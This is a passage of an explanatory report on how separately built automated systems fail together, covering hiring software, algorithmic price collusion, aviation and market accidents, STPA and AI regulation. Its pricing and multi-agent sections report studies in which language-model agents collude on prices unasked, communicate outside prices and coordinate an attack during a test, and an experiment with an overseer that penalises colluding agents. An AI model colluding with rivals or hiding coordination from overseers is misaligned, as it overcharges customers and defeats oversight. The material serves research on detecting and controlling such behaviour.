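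The legal dispute over whether one trial can answer the question for everyone is close to the statistical question about shared models, because both depend on how much the common software, rather than each employer's settings, determines the result. The more the software determines it, the more alike the employers' decisions are, the stronger the case for a class action, and the greater the danger of uniform rejection. One of the software's features compares a CV with a particular job posting, so even an identical program could rank the same person differently for two jobs.

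If the court breaks up the age group, Workday wants its members to be free to sue individually. Each of them would then have to pay for an expert and get data from the employers. Many other applicants may never sue, because they don't know that software assessed them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts think this may be why there have been so few cases. HR Dive describes another lawsuit in California, which accuses Eightfold AI of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. Judge Lin will hear the arguments about Workday on 9 March 2027.

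## What experiments and market data show about interacting algorithms

Pricing programs react to one another because the best price for one seller depends on what its rivals charge, whereas ten hiring tools can reject the same applicant without reacting to one another. Pricing programs are also unusually well studied, since economists have watched them in simulated markets and looked for their effects on real prices.

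### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, paired simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program set the price of one seller's product and tried to maximise that seller's profit. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but each could see both prices from the previous period.

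Each product costs 1 to make. If both sellers think only about today, they end up charging about 1.47, which is the competitive price in this market. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The demand formula gives these profits per period for every 100 potential customers:

| Prices | This seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
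| This seller cuts to 1.66, rival stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

A seller who cuts the price from 1.92 to 1.66 therefore gains 7.3 at once. Suppose the rival would respond to any cut by charging 1.47 for ever, and let δ be the value to the seller today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Keeping the price at 1.92 is worth 33.7/(1 − δ) in total, while cutting it is worth 41.0 + 22.3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is worth more if δ is above about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so a seller who expected retaliation would have good reason not to cut.

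Nobody told the programs about retaliation. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error:

1. The program keeps a table of scores. There are 15 possible prices, so the table has 225 rows, one for each pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged last time. It has 15 columns, one for each price the program could charge now.
2. The program usually charges the price with the highest score in the current row. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but it does this less and less often.
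3. It then updates the score of the price it charged. The new score is (1 − α) × the old score + α × (the profit just earned + δ × the best score in the next row), where α sets how fast it learns.

The program learns about retaliation through the last term. A price cut earns a good profit immediately, but if it leads to a row where both sellers' prices are low, the best score in that row will also be low, which lowers the score of the cut. Retaliating is in the rival's own interest, because a seller who stays at 1.92 while the other charges 1.66 earns only 20.2. The researchers ran simulations because the full process is so complicated that no one has worked out mathematically where a pair will settle.

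Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, average profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### What happens after a price cut

A badly trained program might charge high prices because it failed to find a better price, so high prices alone do not prove collusion. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both resume the strategies they had learned.

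When one program was forced to cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own. If both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low, as if anticipating this response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that program's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

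The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. Without memory of past prices, they couldn't respond to a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. When δ was only 0.35, the measure fell to 16%. This is strong evidence that the threat of punishment, not poor learning, kept prices high in the main experiment.

An auditor who examined one of these programs would find that it did what its owner wanted. Competition law might not help either, because it typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs left no evidence of one.

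### Is the learning too slow to matter?

With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods before their behaviour stabilised. If they changed prices every five minutes, this would take about eight years. A real seller would probably give up long before then, especially because the programs charge many random prices while they learn.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before learning ends, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating, but most of the loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance therefore helps, but the programs would still need a long time together in most shops. Calvano and colleagues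 also point out that prices change much faster in financial markets, though their model doesn't describe those markets.

The set-up was also favourable to collusion, with two identical sellers and steady demand. The researchers relaxed these conditions one at a time:

- With three sellers the profit measure fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.
- When one seller's costs were half the other's, it was 76%.
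- When demand varied unpredictably, it was between 70% and 80%, depending on how much.
- When a rival entered and left the market at random, it fell below 60%.

Each complication weakened collusion but didn't end it. A real market has several of these complications at once, and the researchers didn't test them in combination. Rival sellers may also use quite different programs.

### Language models as pricing agents

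Language models avoid slow learning because their suppliers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of simulated market. In each period the model received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and any notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or revealing that the rival was also a computer.

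The researchers first tested GPT-4 as a monopolist, and it found the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three runs. A careful seller might run this sort of test before using the model.

When two copies of the agent competed, they consistently charged more than the competitive price within 300 periods. How much more they charged depended on seemingly harmless wording in their instructions, which was tested in two versions with 21 runs each. When the instructions said not to "take actions which undermine profitability", the agents earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions instead said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still averaged 1.69, well above the competitive 1.47.

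Agents with either version said yes every time they were asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, so the reminder didn't work by giving them new information.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to avoid price wars, because some of the agents' notes said so. To test this, they returned to an early point in a run and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. Trying to avoid price wars therefore seems to be one cause of the high prices, but the effect was small, and the researchers had also erased the agent's other notes.

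Another test added an instruction that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction led them to take the future into account.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, lower than GPT-4's with the same instructions. Newer models may therefore collude less, but GPT-5.2 still colluded without anyone asking it to.

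A shopkeeper could easily miss the problem. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't. Several shopkeepers could ask this in good faith, get the same answer, and end up overcharging their customers together. An American justice official warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but companies can't easily comply if none of them can see the joint effect.

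### When the rivals differ

Real sellers use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these differences matter, mostly with agents that used DeepSeek-R1, an open model. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted one considered only the near future.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
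|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers reduced prices, as theory predicts. A short-sighted agent has more to gain from cutting its price, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile under real conditions.

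When a language model and a Q-learning program set prices in the same market, customers still paid 8% more than the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless describe this mixture as disrupting collusion entirely, because the two never settled on stable prices. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely helped, because the larger model took the lead and the smaller one followed.

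*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which sellers use models from different families, and finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion. Two sellers using GPT models were enough to prevent a market of four from settling on a price, but mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as groups of identical ones. A rule requiring rival sellers to buy their models from different suppliers might therefore achieve nothing, depending on which models they chose.

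Testing the programs together would be more useful. A seller can run its program against a copy, which might reveal the worst cases, but it can't test against its rivals' programs without obtaining them, and asking for them could itself cause legal trouble. One law firm, quoted by Fish and colleagues, advises companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat this as communication with competitors. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand the programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. Investigators could then rerun the programs under different conditions, which they can't do with human managers.

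### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. The stations must report their price changes, so the researchers had very detailed price records. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, but they knew it had become widely available in 2017.

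They inferred that a station was an adopter if at least two of three things shifted abruptly at about the same time: how often it changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to nearby rivals.

Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins when they adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations shared a local market, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose if both did. A 2020 version of the study found that this rise was 28% and began only about a year after both stations had adopted.

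This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helps a station understand its customers, since stations without competitors should have benefited too. The delay also fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn. Adoption by only one station had no effect. Keppo and colleagues suggest, based on their own experiments, that this may be because a program cannot coordinate with a rival that works differently.

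The main weakness is that nobody observed the software. The researchers inferred its use from pricing behaviour and studied its effect on margins, which also depend on pricing. A new manager or a new strategy from head office might have led a station to change its prices more often and also raised its margins. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and those expecting higher profits may have been keener to do so. The researchers reduced this second problem by predicting each station's adoption from what the rest of its brand was doing, but this can't rule out the effects of other changes that the brand made at the same time.

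Even if the classification is right, the study can't show what the programs had learned because, unlike Calvano's team, the researchers could not force a price cut and watch the response. The laboratory results show that the mechanism can work, and it would explain the rise in margins at the petrol stations. Together, these findings make a good but not conclusive case that algorithms have raised some real prices.

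### How RealPage was different

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that its software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and could train its models only on private data that was at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not have to admit wrongdoing.

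This case concerns a different problem from the pricing experiments, though they are often discussed together. The programs in the experiments belonged to separate sellers and exchanged nothing except public prices. RealPage was a common supplier, and the alleged coordination ran through its product. An investigator could examine that product to see which data it used, but would find nothing improper by examining one of Calvano's programs alone.

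The experiments give some support to restricting data. In Keppo's simulations, giving one agent less information than the other reduced the excess price from 22% to 7%. This suggests that unequal information weakens collusion, but the settlement restricts the data available to all of RealPage's customers, so they would remain equally well informed about each other.

### Groups of agents with bounded roles

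Language-model agents can interact in many ways besides setting prices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divide the possible failures into three types:

- Miscoordination happens when agents have the same aim but fail to work together. Two hospital agents might each cancel a patient's appointment because each expects the other to rebook it.
- Conflict happens when agents have different aims and make things worse for everyone. An insurer's agent and a hospital's agent might bury each other in claims and appeals until neither can deal with the urgent ones.
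- Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as the pricing agents did.

They also list conditions that make these failures more likely, including feedback loops like those in the 2010 Flash Crash. In a small demonstration of miscoordination, they adapted language models to the driving conventions of different countries. The models often failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, even though each followed a convention that works in its own country.

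Many failures occur inside one company's product. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had experts read records of agent teams with fixed roles, such as one agent that writes a program and another that tests it. Roughly a third of the failures involved poor coordination between agents. The others came from the system's design or from inadequate checks on the finished work. The company that built the agents can find such failures by testing them together.

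Collusion between different companies' agents is harder to deal with. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them without being instructed to. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models colluded by communicating through means other than prices. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a real cyberattack during a test, but they were general agents with broad hacking abilities, so the incident is weak evidence about narrow systems.

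### Can an overseer stop collusion?

The simplest remedy, which each company could apply on its own, is to tell its agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini and found that explicit instructions affected how the agents behaved.

Another experiment had a less encouraging result. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that developers should govern groups of agents as societies govern people, through rules, monitoring and penalties. A companion paper tested this in a simulated market where agents chose how much to produce. The researchers compared 90 runs each of agents with no special rules, agents given written instructions not to collude, and agents watched by a separate program that penalised them when it found evidence of coordination.

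Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without special rules and in 5.6% with the overseer. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. This is unusually direct evidence for overseeing the market as well as each agent, but the overseer worked in a small artificial market, and its designers already knew what kind of collusion to expect. A real authority would have the harder task of distinguishing collusion from ordinary changes in costs and demand. The experiment also used different models and a different market from Keppo's, so it remains unclear when instructions to individual agents are enough.

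Some papers make much broader claims without new experiments. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfectly aligning each model can't prevent models from failing together when feedback and collective incentives dominate. They describe a progression from small misunderstandings between a few agents to instability in large networks. They call this classification "conceptual and preliminary" and leave experiments for later.

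Such papers are useful for deciding what to test. For example, Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents in a network, a measure that could apply to a hospital's software as well as to a market. But the papers add little evidence that the failures will happen. Bisconti's team and Pierucci's team both cite market experiments with language models to support their general case, so treating their papers as separate confirmation would count some of the same evidence twice.

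Bisconti and colleagues also warn that a supervising agent may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches if they are built on the same model, which is consistent with what Bhardwaj and colleagues measured. A competition authority that used a language model to look for collusion would therefore need to test it on known cases, including some involving agents built on that same model.

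## What accident investigations found when each part worked as designed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, holds that safety depends on the whole system of machines, people and rules, so reliable parts do not guarantee it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought the car ferries in Washington State to a standstill. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries set off the devices, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks came to remove the cars.

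The device did what the rental company wanted, and a test in a car park would have found nothing wrong with it. People who doubt that local assurance is enough often cite three much worse cases: a mid-air collision, a stock market crash and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. All three support Leveson's claim to some extent, but in each, some parts did not work as they should have.

### Leveson's model

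Engineers have traditionally divided a machine into components, estimated how often each one fails, and combined the estimates. Leveson and Thomas say this works if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and if components don't affect one another through feedback loops. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines. Software adds a problem because it can meet its requirements exactly even when those requirements are wrong.

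Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or a regulator. It sends commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command based on its model of the situation. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can cause this, but so can late feedback or conflicting commands from two controllers.

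STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of using this model to find hazards before an accident. Leveson and Thomas illustrate it with an automatic brake for airliners:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing.
2. They draw the control loop. The pilots arm the brake controller, which sends a command to the wheel brakes. Switches that register weight on the wheels tell the controller that the aircraft has landed.
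3. They ask when each command, or its absence, would be dangerous. The controller might fail to brake after landing, brake during take-off, brake too late, or stop braking too soon.
4. They look for causes. For example, the controller might fail to brake because the switches haven't registered the landing.

According to Leveson and Thomas, a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-sensing switches did not register the landing. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by reversing the thrust of its engines, did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

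Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. Analysts using STPA can therefore include staff, procedures and training, but they still can't inspect a rival company's software.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected and operators can't easily see, which he called complex interaction. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A university also has many complex interactions, but people usually have time to sort out the problems. He also warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex.

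### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, reported on the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft from their radio signals. If two aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich did not receive these instructions automatically.

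| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 103 | Last moment at which the controller could have kept the aircraft far enough apart with a normal descent |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
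| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's captain followed the controller's instruction to descend, although another pilot in the cockpit twice pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command to descend, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

Either form of protection alone would probably have prevented the collision. The investigators think the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The collision is an example of an emergent risk and fits Perrow's warning about safety devices.

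The investigators found no sign that either TCAS unit had malfunctioned, and they concluded that the Boeing's crew had acted correctly. At the control centre, however, one controller was working at two screens on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so he had no visual warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. His direct telephone lines were also off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air traffic company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

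The rules were also at fault. TCAS works reliably only if both crews obey it. In a contract, this would be an assumption. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but elsewhere described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near-collision in Japan 17 months before the collision, when a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Two airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet. In October 2002 the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it.

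### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen more than 4% when they dropped a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from SEC and CFTC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), the joint report of the US regulators of shares and futures. It traces much of the fall to how several trading programs reacted to one another:

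1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
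3. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts while the fund manager's program was still selling. The price of the futures fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price recovered.

The selling program's rule is dangerous because trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, the program sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy.

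The selling program followed its user's settings, and the exchange's safeguard worked. But setting the program to ignore the price was a poor choice for such a large sale, and the fund manager could have avoided it without knowing anything about other traders' programs. WatersTechnology notes that the trader could have sold the contracts as one block or handled the sale personally. Not everyone in the market followed the rules, either. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on that day, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

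CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) credits the five-second pause with the recovery of the whole stock market. CME runs the exchange that paused, so it has an interest in this explanation. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the regulators identified a separate shortage of buyers for individual shares, so a pause in futures trading probably did not solve the whole problem. The pause seems to have loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms, by giving people and programs time to place new orders.

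### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this. Two sensors measured the angle at which the wings met the air, and a high enough reading from either one could make MCAS adjust the tail to bring the nose down.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots used switches on their controls to bring it back up. The switches stopped MCAS, but it could start again after five seconds if the reading was still high. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight, and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

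The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail as MCAS might move it by mistake. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not experience the warnings that the false readings also caused on the real flights. On those flights, the captain's control column shook, which warns that the aircraft may be about to stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

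Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots quickly recognising the problem and following an existing procedure, which included cutting the electrical power that moves the tail. Three crews faced the fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. One of them, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, eventually cut the power and landed safely.

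To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in a million flights. If pilots fail to correct the plane's resulting movement once in 1,000 times, there will be one crash in a billion flights. If the extra alerts confuse them so much that they fail once in ten times, there will be one crash in 10 million flights, or 100 times as many. The pilots were the backup for a sensor fault, but the same fault also set off alerts that made their job harder. Testing MCAS and the pilots' response separately could not reveal this.

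MCAS worked as Boeing had programmed it, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. But the sensors gave false readings, and the design allowed one false reading to start the sequence. Engineers routinely look for single failures that can cause a disaster, so a careful review of the components could also have exposed this weakness. The case is stronger evidence against assessing a function apart from the people who must correct it than against component analysis in general. The NTSB said its report did not analyse what the pilots did, so it can't be used to determine how much the design was to blame.

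### What the cases leave out

People who argue from accidents usually choose dramatic ones in which the parts seemed to work. A researcher could estimate how common such accidents are by counting how many in a random sample of reports involved neither a broken part nor a broken rule, a standard that none of these three accidents clearly meets.

Accident reports also omit the times the same arrangement saved lives. Suppose TCAS prevents ten collisions for every one it helps to cause. Only the collision it helped to cause would lead to a report like the one on Überlingen. Aviation authorities made TCAS compulsory on large aircraft because they expected it to do more good than harm, and one accident can't show they were wrong.

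Commercial flying has much of the complexity and speed that worried Perrow, yet a fatal accident now happens about once in several million flights. Aviation reached this rate while regulators certified aircraft and their equipment, trained and licensed crews, and shared the findings of accident investigations across companies and countries. This history doesn't show which practice helped most, but it suggests that certifying components is useful when someone also studies how they work together.

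The table shows that many of the remedies for these accidents were local. It includes changes that investigators or companies proposed and some that would have been available beforehand.

| Remedy | Who could adopt it alone |
|---|---|
| Keep at least two controllers on duty | The Zurich control centre |
| Follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it | No single airline, because both crews must do it |
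| Set a price limit on a large automatic sale | The fund manager |
| Pause futures trading during a sudden fall | The exchange |
| Use the same standards to cancel mistaken trades | No single exchange |
| Test pilots with every alert that a fault would cause | Boeing |

Some of the remedies work only if everyone involved adopts the same rule, because what is safe for one crew depends on which rule the other crew follows. Two driverless cars meeting at a single-lane bridge need a shared tie-breaking rule for the same reason. A body above the separate companies has to choose the common rule or get them to agree on one. ICAO filled this role in aviation and financial regulators filled it in markets, so having one did not require a law covering machines in every field.

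A sector's authorities can also pass lessons from one company to the others. The NTSB asked the FAA to have makers of all other US-certified airliners consider the effect of multiple alerts, and to inform regulators abroad. But shared investigation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that methods of assessing human error were unsatisfactory. After an Air France crash in 2009, French investigators found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. They asked Europe's aviation regulator to study a dedicated warning. In February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, that recommendation was closed with a response rated only "partially adequate".

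### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software, and took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. Leveson (2003) also judged an STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

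These are large claims from the people who developed and teach the method. The blind tests would be the strongest evidence, but Leveson and Thomas give no details of them and refer readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily better, because engineers have limited time and some items may never matter. A fairer test would give the same new design to equally skilled teams using different methods, then compare their lists with the problems that appeared in use.

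STPA is still worth using alongside component analysis. Seven months before the Lion Air crash, Leveson and Thomas warned analysts in the STPA handbook not to assume that human operators would perform as expected. An analyst who followed that advice would have questioned Boeing's main assumption about the pilots, though an STPA team at Boeing might not have prevented the crashes.

Some people want to apply the same thinking to AI. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, its fellow Jeffrey Snover argued after a STAMP workshop at MIT that "AI safety" wrongly treats AI as a whole system when it is only a component of one. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend assuring the use of a model instead of the model itself. Snover's argument is an opinion and provides no evidence that STPA finds more hazards in AI systems than other methods do.

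### From written rules to learned behaviour

TCAS, the selling program and MCAS all followed rules that people had written, so investigators could work out what each should have done with a given input. "Worked as designed" therefore had a fairly clear meaning. The phrase is less clear for a neural network. SMIRK's pedestrian detector met its overall requirement while missing some pedestrians, so each miss was a detection failure that the specification allowed.

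The accidents are still relevant to learned systems because the same problems can arise between their parts. Two AI advisers can give a nurse opposite instructions, and a backup can become overloaded when many machines need it at once, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut. Analysts can look for such problems without knowing how a network works inside, by starting from the commands it can give and asking when each would be dangerous.

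Causes of failure are harder to find in a neural network than in a conventional brake controller. Engineers can list the conditions under which the controller will fail to register a landing. Nobody can list every image that a network will misread, so engineers have to rely on tests, which may miss the combination of circumstances that leads to an accident.

A system is also harder to analyse when it can issue many different commands. For the hospital's restricted appointment assistant, analysts have only one kind of command to examine. For a medical chatbot, they would have to sort the possible answers into groups, and they could easily put a dangerous answer in a group they had judged safe.

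## Sector regulators and general AI laws compared

Aviation authorities made rules for collision-avoidance devices without any general law on automated machines, because they already regulated all of aviation. Governments disagree about whether AI can be regulated the same way. The American and British governments rely mainly on each field's existing regulators, while the European Union has written one law for AI in every field. In 2026 EU legislators fought over whether to remove regulated products from that law, so supporters of each model had to answer the other side's best arguments.

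### Four products under three regimes

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads retinal photographs | Medical device law | Medical device law | Medical device law, plus AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Discrimination law and some state AI laws | Equality and data protection law | The same kinds of law, plus AI Act duties from December 2027 |
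| Emergency brake on a forklift truck | Workplace safety law | Workplace and product safety law | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Program that sets petrol prices | Competition law and some state laws on pricing software | Competition law | Competition law |

The regimes differ least for the retinal program, which has a specialist regulator everywhere, and most for the hiring tool. Neither the United States nor Britain has a regulator for hiring software, so an applicant who suspects discrimination may have to sue, as Derek Mobley did. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a "high-risk" use. Makers of such software will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight before they sell it.

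The AI Act puts no such duties on the petrol program, although pricing is where researchers have the best evidence of harm from interaction between systems. The Act classifies each system by its purpose, so it is a central framework in the sense that it sets common legal duties, but it does little to supervise how systems behave together. Makers of high-risk systems must document how their products interact with other AI systems. This might reveal that an insulin program is receiving stale readings, but it would not help with two sellers whose programs only track each other's public prices.

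### What Congress has done with the White House plan

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators would oversee AI in the fields they know, with the help of industry-led standards. Congress would also override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but could not regulate how companies develop AI.

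This plan suits the retinal program better than the hiring tool. If no federal agency checks hiring software before employers use it, and Congress stops states from filling the gap, applicants will have to rely on general discrimination law and obtain the evidence needed to use it.

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the plan. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in the House. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split the draft by subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the resulting bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

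The bill's safety section, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside verification. A program that only reads retinal photographs needs far less computing. The bill would therefore leave most narrow products to their sector regulators, though it might give those regulators information about a general model that several products share.

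In November Trahan proposed a revision that would let stronger state laws stay in force. It would also set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The office sounds close to the kind of body the White House opposes, but Trahan had not yet released the full text.

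Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP still expects them to struggle to prevent those harms, since President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. Congress also has its own dispute about central bodies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers.

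### Britain's common principles

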